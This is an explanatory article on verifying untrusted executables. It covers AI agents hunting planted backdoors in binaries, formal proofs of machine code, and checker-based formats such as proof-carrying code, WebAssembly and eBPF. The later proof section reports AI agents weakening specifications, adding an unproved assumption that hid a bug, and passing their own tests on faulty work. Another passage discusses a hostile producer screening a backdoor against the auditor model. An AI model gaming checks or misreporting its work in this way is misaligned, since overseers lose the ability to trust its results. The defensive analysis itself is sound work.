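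The best AI agents now understand small executables about as well as skilled people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that human analysts had already studied. Like the analysts, the models could read the code but not run it. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point (out of seven) of the top group of humans on both programs.

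The people followed the program's structure and often returned to functions they had already seen, while the strong agents jumped around the file, fetched large amounts of code and rarely looked at any of it twice. The agents' approach works best when the whole program fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers measured 4,000 real executables and found that, depending on the group, 1.9% to 39.1% of the decompiled programs did not fit even in a million-token window. Disassembled programs needed about twice as much space.

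An auditor looking for a backdoor has to find a few lines in a much larger program. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues used a benchmark called BinaryAudit to test whether AI agents could do this (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). They planted backdoors in open-source servers and gave the agents the executables, without source, along with Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the malicious function. The researchers made little effort to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily.

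Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, found 49%. The models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time when given clean files.

In one successful run, Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the web server lighttpd in less than five minutes. The backdoor ran commands hidden in a web request. Opus searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing, so it listed the functions that each library imported. One library imported `popen`, which runs a command, and Opus traced the call to a function that still had the name `li_check_debug_header`. A hostile producer would probably have removed such a revealing name.

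#### The backdoor that Claude explained away

The researchers also changed dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses, so that it would run any command sent in a particular field of a network request. Opus 4.6 found the text `/bin/sh`, the name of the program that runs commands. It traced the text to the right function and saw the call, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running scripts and moved on.

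That explanation was plausible because dnsmasq has such a feature, but Opus never checked where the command came from. An evaluator can guard against this mistake by requiring the auditor to trace the inputs of every call that runs a command or sends data.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake on another file. It described in detail how an attacker could run commands through one of a server's settings, but the real code only reads a number. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports that text a producer places in a file can also mislead a model that reads it.

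### Later models and other tests

These results are from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then. The benchmark's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, includes no model newer than GPT-5.4, so it has no results for Claude Opus 5.5, Fable or GPT-6. Other tests cover some later models but measure different skills.

In *CrackMeBench*, published in May 2026, agents had five minutes to find a password or other input that a small program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. The longest of these programs had only 54 lines of source.

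*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 public puzzles that required the agent to recover a secret string from a program. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 62.4%. On the harder puzzles, agents usually disassembled the program but could not work out what it did. Of the runs that hit a limit on spending or rounds, only 10–14% succeeded when the limit was raised. The models could also give some of the answers from the puzzle descriptions alone, presumably because they had seen published solutions in training.

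SRE-Bench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0%, avoids this problem by using 19 private programs that average about 17,000 lines. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%, also without safeguards or a spending limit. With safeguards on and the length of each run limited, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the files for which it had a result, and Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3%, but it often refused on safety grounds and had results for only 181 of the 262 files.

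Some of the tasks resemble a search for backdoors, because the agent has to trigger hidden behaviours that a player would not normally reach in a game. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.57 out of 6 and Fable 5.1 averaged 2.69, while GPT-6 Astra had no graded results. However, the agents did not have to work out whether anything was hidden, and there were no clean files to test for false alarms.

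SRE-Bench also shows that a producer can gain by making a file hard to analyse. Doing so cut Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 to 0.32 out of 6, but lowered GPT-6 Astra's by only 0.10.

Project Ire is a Microsoft AI agent that decides whether a file is malware. In tests reported in August 2025, it caught 83% of malicious Windows drivers and flagged 2% of harmless ones. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automatic tools could not classify, it caught only 26% of the malicious files and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. A year later, Microsoft's *Project Ire* still gave the driver results as its main figures. In 2026, Ire also correctly identified a malicious file that only one of 72 security products had flagged when Microsoft picked it up.

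### How many alarms are real

If one executable in 10,000 contains a backdoor, an auditor that detects 49% of backdoored files and flags 28% of clean ones would raise, on average, 0.49 real alarms and about 2,800 false ones for every 10,000 files. About one alarm in 5,700 would be real.

That calculation combines the best model's detection rate with an average false-alarm rate for all the models, so it doesn't describe any actual auditor. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* gives results for Opus 4.6 alone. The model passed about 75% of its runs on eight clean-file tasks. If every failure was a false alarm, its false-alarm rate was about 25%. The table repeats the calculation for other systems, assuming their rates would be the same for the files in this example.

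| Auditor | Bad files found | Clean files flagged | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detection rate with average false-alarm rate | 49% | 28% | 5,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | about 25% | 5,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% | 3,500 |
| Project Ire, difficult files | 26% | 4% | 1,500 |
| Lily, with an earlier release to compare | 83% | 4.3% | 520 |
| Project Ire, drivers | 83% | 2% | 240 |

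Quesma also reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors and flagged no clean files. This is encouraging, but the test was small. If the model had about 24 clean runs, as Opus 4.6 did, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12.5% by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, only one alarm in 2,700 would be real.

The chance that a flagged file is malicious depends as much on the share of malicious files in the test as on the auditor's skill. Microsoft reports that 89% of the difficult files Ire flagged were malicious, but the published rates imply that more than half of all the files in that test were malicious, far more than one in 10,000.

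If one file in 10,000 is bad, an auditor that detects 49% of bad files would raise about as many false alarms as real ones when it flags one clean file in 20,000, or 0.005%. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, at which more than four in five alarms would be real.

An alarm is more likely to be real when an evaluator has a single file and a reason to distrust its producer. If the chance of a backdoor is one in ten, an alarm from Opus 4.6 would be correct about 18% of the time, which is enough to justify a closer look.

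Evaluators can also reduce false alarms by asking the agent for an input that triggers the suspicious behaviour, then running the program on that input in isolation. Gemini's imaginary backdoor would have failed this test at once. The test also makes repeated runs of an agent more useful. In SRE-Bench, at least one of four attempts by GPT-6 Astra was fully correct for 99.2% of the files, but the benchmark's private grader was needed to identify the correct attempts. When the agent is looking for a trigger, evaluators can identify them by running the program on each proposed input.

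### What a clean audit is worth

Testing each alarm does nothing about the backdoors that an auditor misses. Suppose again that the ward's service has a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor. Opus 4.6 would pass 51% of backdoored files and about 75% of clean ones, so after a clean audit the chance of a backdoor would be

(0.1 × 0.51) / (0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.07

A clean result from the audit would lower the risk of a backdoor only from 10% to about 7%. If the auditor found 95% of backdoors and flagged 5% of clean files, a clean result would lower the risk to about 0.6%, so better models could make audits much more useful. Running the same model again helps less than one might expect. Opus 4.6 had about three runs at each of BinaryAudit's 19 backdoor tasks, and it failed every run on at least five of them.

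These calculations assume that the backdoor is about as hard to find as the ones in the benchmark. A producer as capable as the auditor can hide one much better. If it has access to the same model, it can run the audit first and deliver only a version that passes. The model would then have almost no chance of detecting the backdoor, however well it had done on benchmarks. A clean result would even be slight evidence of a backdoor, because the model sometimes flags honest files by mistake but would almost never flag a file screened this way.

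Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their malware to publicly available models, and recommend private ones for defence. An evaluator can choose the auditor after the file arrives, as Wheeler suggests choosing the second compiler after an attack. This makes it harder for the producer to prepare, but different models may still miss the same things. The auditor also has to check every path through the program, because the producer needs to hide only one.

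For the ward's service, a clean audit by a strong model is good evidence that the producer has not left an obvious fault in the file. If the producer may be hostile and is as capable as the auditor, the evaluator should not approve the file based on that audit.

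## Proving properties of the machine code

A proof about an executable covers every input, so a producer cannot evade it by choosing a trigger that nobody would guess. Somebody has to write down exactly what the program must do and then find the proof. This used to be so slow that experts attempted it only for small, critical programs. AI agents have recently made finding proofs much faster, but people still have to check that the specification is right.

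### A theorem about twelve bytes

A proof about machine code starts from a formal model of the processor, which defines how each instruction changes the registers, flags and memory. The theorem then has a precondition, which describes the state in which the code starts, and a postcondition, which describes the state in which it must finish. For the `max` function, with inputs *a* and *b*, they could be:

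```
Precondition:   the words 6b01001f, 1a81c000, d65f03c0 are at address A
                the processor is about to run the instruction at A
                w0 = a, w1 = b, register 30 = r
Postcondition:  the processor is about to run the instruction at r
                w0 = the larger of a and b, read as signed numbers
                memory, registers 1 to 30 and the stack pointer
                are unchanged
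```

The theorem to prove is that every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition reaches a state satisfying the postcondition. The postcondition must also limit what else the program may change. Otherwise, a program could return the right number and also overwrite a patient's file.

The proof works through the instructions. As in the lifted version of `max`, the select instruction keeps *a* if the subtraction *a* − *b* leaves Z = 0 and N = V. Z is set when the result is zero, N is the result's top bit, and V is set on signed overflow. The proof must show that this condition means *a* > *b*.

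- If the subtraction did not overflow, V is 0 and N correctly shows whether the difference is negative. N = V then means that *a* is at least *b*, and Z = 0 rules out equality.
- If it did overflow, V is 1 and the top bit is the opposite of what it should be. N = V then means that the true difference is positive, so again *a* > *b*.

In both cases `w0` ends up with the larger number, and the last instruction jumps to *r*. These few lines cover all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs of inputs.

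A solver can do the same work automatically. It takes a question about fixed-width numbers and either finds values that fit or proves that there are none. For the altered file, in which the middle word is 1a818000, the question is:

```
Find 32-bit a and b such that
   (a if a > b as unsigned numbers, otherwise b)
differs from
   (a if a > b as signed numbers, otherwise b)
```

One answer is *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, for which the altered code returns −1. In the original file, both lines use the signed comparison, and the solver reports that no such values exist.

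Suppose the precondition also requires *a* and *b* to be non-negative. The solver then finds no counterexample to the altered file either, because the two comparisons give the same result for all such numbers. Tests on non-negative inputs would all pass for the same reason. Unlike a tester's choice of inputs, however, the precondition is part of the theorem, so anyone who used the theorem in a proof about the ward's dosing service would have to show that the service never calls the function with a negative number.

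A solver would also have caught the recurring error that Chacón Sartori found in Claude's edits, where a range check kept the signed condition. It could find a number, such as 10, that the edited program accepts but should reject under the request.

### What loops and memory add

Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by applying `max` in a loop. The list can have any length, so a proof cannot follow the instructions one by one to the end. It needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program returns to the top of the loop. Here the invariant could be that `w0` holds the largest number read so far.

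The loop invariant is that `w0` holds the largest of the first *i* numbers. This is true at the start, when *i* is 1 and `w0` holds the first number. If it is true for *i*, the theorem about `max` shows that it is still true after the program looks at one more number. When *i* reaches the length of the list, `w0` must hold the largest number in the whole list. The precondition has to exclude an empty list, and a separate argument has to show that the loop ends, for example because the count of remaining numbers falls each time. Checking these steps is mostly mechanical, but somebody has to think of the invariant, which can be hard for real programs.

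A different problem arises if the program keeps its running result in memory instead of a register and happens to store it in the third slot of the list. Given 5, 2 and 9, it first stores 5 there, overwriting the 9, so it ends up reporting 5 instead of 9. The theorem therefore needs a precondition that the result and the list occupy separate memory. A large program has thousands of memory regions, so listing every pair that must not overlap would be impractical.

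Separation logic handles this by treating the right to use a piece of memory as something that only one part of the program can hold at a time. The proof of a function mentions only the memory it uses, and everything else carries over unchanged. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, explain how this works when several processor cores share a counter. The counter has a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. To take the lock, a core swaps a 1 into the word and reads the old value in a single indivisible step. The invariant is:

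```
either the word is 0 and the right to use the counter is with the lock,
or the word is 1 and some core has that right
```

A core that reads 0 gains the right to use the counter, and the proof can then treat that core as if it were running alone, without listing the possible orders in which the cores might act. A core that reads 1 tries again. A core must give up the right before resetting the word to 0.

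The same rule exposed a bug in xv6, a small teaching version of Unix. One function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof failed at the instruction that made the change because the function lacked write permission for that memory.

### Carrying seL4's proof down to the binary

The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core kept as small as possible). Researchers first proved, in more than 200,000 lines, that its C code meets a detailed specification. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the result from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 instructions that the standard compiler GCC produced from them.

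"Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel" separately translates the seL4 kernel's C source and its compiled Arm instructions into one simple language of steps and jumps. The tool that translates the instructions also proves each translation correct against a formal Arm model. Solvers then compare the two versions of every function and show that the binary does only what the C allows. Because this method checks the compiler's output, GCC can contain bugs as long as they did not affect this binary.

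The researchers had also tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, particularly where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard's rules. They removed that risk by comparing the binary with the exact definition used in the earlier proof.

The result covered every function in the earlier proof at GCC's first optimisation level, which made the kernel 15–20% slower than at the usual second level. At the second level, the tools could model 98% of the functions and prove most of the modelled functions that had no loops. Like the C proof, it left out the assembly routines and the accesses that control hardware directly. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes later work on 64-bit RISC-V.

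An evaluator without source code has no C proof to extend, but can still compare the instructions with a specification. The lifting tool may be a problem, though, because it failed on several hand-written assembly routines.

### Starting from the instructions alone

HolBA and IsaBIL can prove properties of a binary without its source. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the HolBA method on a function that adds one to a 64-bit number. The precondition is that register 10 holds *x*, and the postcondition is that it holds *x* + 1. HolBA lifts the instructions, follows every path with *x* unknown, and turns the result back into a theorem about the original RISC-V code. Even this specification involves a decision, because it lets the largest 64-bit number wrap around to zero, and a program that counts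 doses might need an error instead.

HolBA was also tried on ChaCha20, a widely used cipher. Lifting and following the compiled program's 847 instructions took a few minutes. The proof covers the correctness of the calculation in the main loop's body, not the cipher's security. HolBA was then used to verify two hand-written operating system kernel routines, 81 instructions in all, that save and restore a program's registers. The kernel's author checked the routines' specifications by hand.

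*IsaBIL* (Griffin, Dongol and Raad, 2025) can prove that a program is incorrect as well as that it is correct. One example is an old flaw in cURL, a program for transferring data, which could release the same memory twice. This may let an attacker control what the program writes. The proof follows a chain of four functions, totalling 253 lines of assembly, from one that outsiders can call to the flaw. Such a proof is useful after an audit because it shows that a reported flaw is real even if nobody has built an input to trigger it.

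IsaBIL's examples totaled 612 lines of RISC-V assembly and took 3,266 lines of proof. The proofs apply to code lifted by an existing tool, so a lifting mistake could make them misleading. HolBA avoids this risk by proving each lifting step.

### Fast cryptography without a trusted author

*s2n-bignum*, a library from Amazon Web Services, contains hand-written assembly routines for the arithmetic on very large numbers that much of modern cryptography needs. Each routine has a proof that its mathematical result is correct, checked by HOL Light, a proof checker with a very small core. The proofs relate the machine code directly to a mathematical specification, so they need no C version.

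AWS has since added AES-XTS, a method of encrypting stored data. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* explains that the assembly processes five blocks of data at once and is too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. The AES-XTS proof was the largest in the library so far.

Experts wrote this code and its proofs. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues published in 2023, is more relevant to AI because a program writes the assembly, and that program doesn't have to be trusted. It starts from a correct but ordinary version of a cryptographic calculation. It then makes random changes to the assembly, such as reordering instructions or choosing different ones, times each version on the processor where the code will run, and keeps the changes that don't slow the code down. The best results were faster than the output of the standard compilers GCC and Clang. Some set speed records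 on recent Intel processors for arithmetic used in secure web connections and Bitcoin.

A separate checker then compares the fast assembly with a reference program. It expresses each output of both programs as a formula over the inputs, simplifies the formulas by fixed rules, and accepts the assembly only if they match. The researchers proved the checker correct, and the reference comes from a system that proves its code implements the intended mathematics. A bug in the random search can therefore waste time or lead to a rejection, but it cannot make the checker accept wrong assembly.

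An AI model could replace the random search without weakening this guarantee. The evaluator would read a short, slow reference program, the model would write the fastest machine code it could, and the checker would determine whether the two programs are equivalent. This would suit SuperCoder's attempts at assembly optimisation, which currently rely on tests. Similarly, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *s2n-bignum-bench* that researchers can now prove an optimised routine in AWS's library equivalent to one written to be easy to verify.

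CryptOpt's routines are unusually well suited to verification because they are short, run straight through without loops, and have an exact mathematical definition. The ward's service waits for requests, reads files and handles errors, so nobody could check it by simplifying a few formulas.

### Proofs written by AI agents

In March 2026, language models still seemed far from writing proofs about machine code. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex the 2,284 statements that experts had proved for s2n-bignum, and it proved 5.3% of them at its high effort setting. But it had one attempt at each and could not run the proof checker, which people run constantly while writing a proof.

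Agents that can run the checker have proved far more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude to prove properties of the whole xv6 kernel, which compiles to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. For example, the theorem shows that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. It covers eight cores running at once, interrupts at any moment and power failures, as well as the machine code of the shell and several other programs.

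In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents write a small JavaScript engine and prove that its executables never crash on any input. Because the engine translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs, most of the machine code it will run does not exist when the proof is written. The agents therefore had to prove a general statement about everything its code generator can produce.

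| | seL4's C code | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proof | people | AI agents, directed by two researchers | AI agents, directed by one researcher |
| Program | about 9,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 6,500 lines of C |
| Main property | does what its specification says | prints only what the commands allow | never crashes |
| Lines of proof | over 200,000 | about 1.6 million | about 485,000 |
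| Effort | about 20 person-years | 102 days | 29 days |
| Requests typed by researchers | – | 6,058 | 182 |

The xv6 and SafeJIT proofs cover executables, but the seL4 column omits the later work on the binary. The three properties also differ in strength. An engine that gave wrong answers or ran forever would still satisfy SafeJIT's theorem, and the xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything.

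Even with those differences, the change in cost is very large. The Claude subscriptions for xv6 cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. The subscription price may understate the cost of running the model, since the 235 million output tokens alone would have cost about $5,900 at the rate engrlog quotes for Opus 4.6. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) likewise used Claude to prove one stage of a compiler correct, in about 96 hours. Experts took several months to prove a closely related stage, though Claude had their proof as a template.

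Agents also make it practical to keep a proof up to date. Changing one line of xv6's source moves addresses throughout the executable and breaks proofs that mention them. Few people would want to repair thousands of lines of proof by hand after every compilation. Over 26 kernel updates, an agent took a median of 35 minutes to update the proof, and about 12 hours in the slowest case.

#### What still took experts

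Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both experienced verification researchers, wrote about 160,000 words of instructions. The agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing useful abstractions or deciding which part of the kernel should be allowed to use which memory. Several times, an agent spent days adding definitions without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard the work and start again with a more precise request. Ebner intervened less often, but on the fifth day he noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, and the agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof to it.

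A hospital could now reasonably consider commissioning a proof for a program as small as the dosing service, if it could find someone able to direct the work. A proof would be harder to justify for a program that resizes photos. A web browser is much larger than any of these programs, and SafeJIT's code generator lacks an advanced optimiser, the component where most code generator bugs in commercial JavaScript engines occur.

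Nobody in these projects proved properties of a program that a model had written directly as machine code. A theorem about such a program would take the same form, but the proof might be harder to find, because the agents relied on function names, regular stack use and other patterns that compilers produce. Ebner also compiled the engine in ways that made the proof easier, and a producer writing machine code could imitate those choices.

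### What remains in the trusted base

The proof checker Rocq checks all 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof, so nobody has to read them, but someone still has to read the theorem. The theorem's statement about console output depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, which include the model of memory and devices, and on about 21,000 lines describing the processor.

#### The specification

Even with a flawless proof that it meets its specification, the ward's service would endanger patients if the specification required it to reply with the larger of the calculated dose and the permitted limit instead of the smaller. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written and proved by AI agents, reports a real error of this sort. A routine for deriving encryption keys contained a transposition but passed every proof because the specification did not rule it out.

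A theorem can also be true for an uninteresting reason. At one point, the xv6 theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the computer had a fresh disk whenever it restarted, so the theorem did not establish whether files survived. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

An agent that controls the specification may weaken it to make a proof succeed. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes did this, and one added an unproved assumption that hid a bug it had not noticed. The evaluator should therefore set the theorem before the agent starts and check afterwards that it has not changed, rather than rely on the agent's report. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built programs for checking other tools' answers, and the agents' own tests passed on faulty work.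 One comparison passed because the file names were wrong and it compared no files.

#### The model of the machine

Two bugs in SafeJIT survived a completed proof because the proof relied on an overly optimistic model of the computer. The engine stored memory addresses in 48 bits, and the model assumed that Linux would never hand out an address longer than that. On some RISC-V machines Linux can, and the engine would then have cut off part of the address and used the wrong memory. The model also ignored that a processor may keep running an old copy of instructions after a program has replaced them. An agent based on a different AI model found both weaknesses within minutes when Ebner asked it to criticise the assumptions. Once he had corrected the model, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

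Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model against an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but their model had the disk carrying out requests in order, whereas the emulated disk could reorder them. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model that could let one core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed.

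#### The proof checker and the file

Proof checkers such as HOL Light accept a theorem only if a small core program has approved every step. They also let users add assumptions or leave temporary gaps, so an evaluator has to list the assumptions on which the theorem depends. Rao and colleagues do this automatically and mark any answer that adds an assumption as cheating.

Solvers are large programs, and a bug in one could produce a false proof. HolBA relies on the solver Z3 for some steps. The seL4 binary proof also relied on solvers, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to repeat its reasoning in a more dependable checker.

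The proof must also be about the file that will run. In the xv6 project, an ordinary script copied the kernel's bytes into Rocq, so the script is part of the trusted base. In the SafeJIT project, a separate program instead compared the bytes in the proof with the executable. An evaluator should make the same comparison with the copy that the hospital installs.

#### Hardware, timing and other omissions

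A theorem about the instructions applies to a real processor only if the processor carries them out as the model describes. *Trust boundary and review guide*, from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, lists what its project's theorem leaves out. The project relies on s2n-bignum's processor models, and the theorem does not cover timing, caches, power use, hardware faults or errors in the processor's design. It also does not establish that the customer's processor supports the special instructions in the code.

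A program's running time can reveal a secret even when every answer is right. Suppose a program compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It correctly accepts or rejects every password, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is correct. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time.

To rule this out, a proof has to show that two runs differing only in their secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) provides a way to prove this for s2n-bignum's assembly. The method does not yet cover speculative execution, in which a processor starts instructions before determining whether they are needed and can leak secrets through the traces they leave.

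## Requiring code that a small checker can accept or reject

An evaluator who receives an arbitrary executable has to find a proof about it or pay somebody to find one. When commissioning a new program, the evaluator can instead announce in advance that a small, simple checker will examine it, and send back anything the checker rejects. The producer then has the hard job of producing a program that passes, and the evaluator only has to choose the rules and trust the checker.

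### Shipping a proof with the program

Proof-carrying code is the most general version of this idea. Necula and Lee (1996) introduced it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* to let an operating system kernel run machine code from untrusted users at full speed.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag followed by a number. It gives the user's code the address of one entry, in register `r0`. The code may read both parts, but it may change the number only if the tag is not zero. A simplified program that adds one to the number would be:

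```
r2 = memory[r0]            read the tag
r1 = memory[r0 + 8]        read the number
r1 = r1 + 1
if r2 = 0, go to the return
memory[r0 + 8] = r1        write the new number
return
```

The process has four steps:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It says what the code may assume when it starts, and what must be true for each kind of instruction to be safe.
2. A program called a condition generator works backwards through the instructions. Each read adds a requirement that the address is readable, each write adds one that it is writable, and a branch makes the requirements after it conditional.
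3. The producer proves the resulting statement and puts the proof in the file with the machine code.
4. The kernel runs the same generator on the code it received, and a checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement. The code then runs without further checks.

For the program above, the statement is:

```
If    r0 and r0 + 8 are readable,
      and r0 + 8 is writable whenever the tag is not 0,
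then  r0 is readable,
      r0 + 8 is readable,
      and if the tag is not 0, r0 + 8 is writable.
```

This is easy to prove. Necula and Lee's version found the tag's address by adding 8 and then subtracting it again, so its proof also had to show that the two operations cancel out in 64-bit arithmetic. Their checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check that proof on a workstation of the time.

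Suppose somebody deletes the branch, so that the program always writes the number. The generator now requires `r0 + 8` to be writable whatever the tag is. The policy doesn't guarantee that, so the old proof no longer fits and nobody can construct a valid new one. If a valid proof still fits after a change, the changed code also obeys the policy, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a compiler or a hostile AI model wrote the code, or who wrote the proof. A digital signature doesn't offer this protection, since even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously, as Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) points out.

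Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Each filter had 8 to 47 instructions of hand-written assembly, and checking its proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as filters in the kernel's existing format, which an interpreter checked at every step. For the one filter whose timings they plotted, the time saved equaled the time spent checking the proof after about 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on their network.

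The filters had no loops. For a program with loops, the producer also supplies the invariants. The evaluator doesn't have to trust these invariants, because the proof has to establish them. Finding invariants was the main difficulty, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs unless compilers produced the proofs automatically. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can write proofs as long as the one for xv6.

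### Formats that are easy to check

An easier option is to allow only code that a simple program can confirm is safe. The producer has to follow the format's rules but doesn't need to prove anything.

#### Native Client

Google introduced Native Client in 2009 to run x86 machine code from websites in its Chrome browser. The main difficulty was the one that Bockenek's five bytes illustrate, where a jump into the middle of an instruction runs a different instruction. Native Client dealt with it through a few rules:

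- No instruction may cross a boundary between 32-byte blocks.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction that the checker has seen.
- Before an indirect jump, the code must clear the last five bits of the address, which moves the destination back to the start of a block. A jump to address 1,001, for example, would go to 992.
- The code may not contain system calls or certain other instructions.

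With these rules, the checker needs only one pass through the file to find every instruction that could run. The original 32-bit version used the processor's memory segments to confine reads and writes. An approved program could use only its own memory and could reach the outside world only through services the browser offered. The checker had fewer than 600 C statements, and the rules slowed standard benchmarks by about 5% on average.

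Even this small checker had faults. Outside researchers found some in Google's 2009 contest, and in 2012 Greg Morrisett and colleagues built a replacement and proved it correct in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. In 2015, Google's own researchers escaped from the sandbox by accessing parts of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flipped in neighbouring parts, which changed instructions that the checker had already approved. One flipped bit could make a jump use a register whose address the code had not made safe. The attack did not exploit any mistake in the rules. Google banned the instruction that made it practical, and later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly.

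#### WebAssembly

A WebAssembly validator also makes one pass through the code, keeping track of the type of every value. An addition, for example, must have two numbers of the right type available. Jumps can go only to the start or end of a surrounding block, and the program cannot reach its own return addresses, which avoids most of the control-flow problems that make disassembly difficult. Some checks have to wait until the program runs, such as whether each memory access falls inside the program's own memory and whether each indirect call goes to a function of the expected type.

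A C program compiled to WebAssembly can pass validation and still write past the end of one of its buffers, overwriting another variable. It can also run forever unless the host stops it. In 2019, Abhinav Jangda and colleagues found that standard benchmarks compiled to WebAssembly took about 50% longer to run in browsers than as ordinary executables.

The processor can't run WebAssembly directly, so the compiler that translates it is part of the trusted base. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 vulnerabilities in Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly outside browsers. That was three times as many as in all of 2025. Wasmtime's developers had found 11 of them in a three-week search with AI tools. Six were in Wasmtime's two compilers, including two critical ones that let a program reach memory outside its sandbox.

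In one of the critical cases, a program could pass the bounds check for one address and then use a different one. According to JuliaLang's security advisory *Wasmtime*, the bug affected only AArch64 machines using 64-bit WebAssembly memories, and only when a protection against speculative execution attacks was off. Researchers had formally verified this compiler's translation rules, but nobody updated their model when a later version changed the rules. When the developers did update it, the verification tool reported the same bug. A proof of a compiler is therefore good evidence only for the version it covers.

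#### eBPF

Linux checks each eBPF program when somebody loads it into the kernel. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Keel* that the kernel's verifier follows every path through the program, recording the range of values each register could hold. It accepts the program only if it can establish that all memory accesses are safe and that the program always finishes. A firewall filter that discarded every packet would meet both conditions, because neither covers whether the program does its intended job.

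The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it does not record how values are related. In one example, a program writes *u* bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and then writes up to 800 − *u* more bytes directly after them. The second write cannot go past byte 800, because *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier treats the second write's starting point and length as two unrelated numbers between 0 and 800, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

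The opposite mistake, accepting an unsafe program, is rarer but much more serious. At a hacking competition in 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in how the verifier tracked 32-bit values to take full control of a Linux computer. The same year, Luke Nelson and colleagues reported 16 bugs in the compilers that turn approved eBPF programs into machine code. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues have since spent several years proving parts of the verifier correct, and found that some steps gave wrong results on their own, which a later step corrected. Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, guard against the remaining errors while the program runs, which slows it by 1.2% on average.

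### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof-carrying code could let Linux accept safe programs that its eBPF verifier rejects. Sun (2025) proposed this in *bpf*. When the verifier can't prove that a program is safe, the kernel requests a proof of the missing fact from an outside solver, such as that a write stays within 800 bytes. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. With this addition, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected.

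Cai and colleagues then tried to prove that checker correct and found 13 bugs. One was that the checker accepted a rule for simplifying comparisons between two products even when the products could overflow. The rule replaces *ya* < *xa* with *y* < *x* when *a* is positive. This works for ordinary numbers, but a signed 8-bit number can only go up to 127, so 64 × 2 overflows and becomes −128. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the first comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, while the second is 64 < 0, which is false.

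A single false statement can be used to "prove" anything. The researchers used this one to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any claim the kernel required. An attacker could have used it to get an unsafe program past the verifier.

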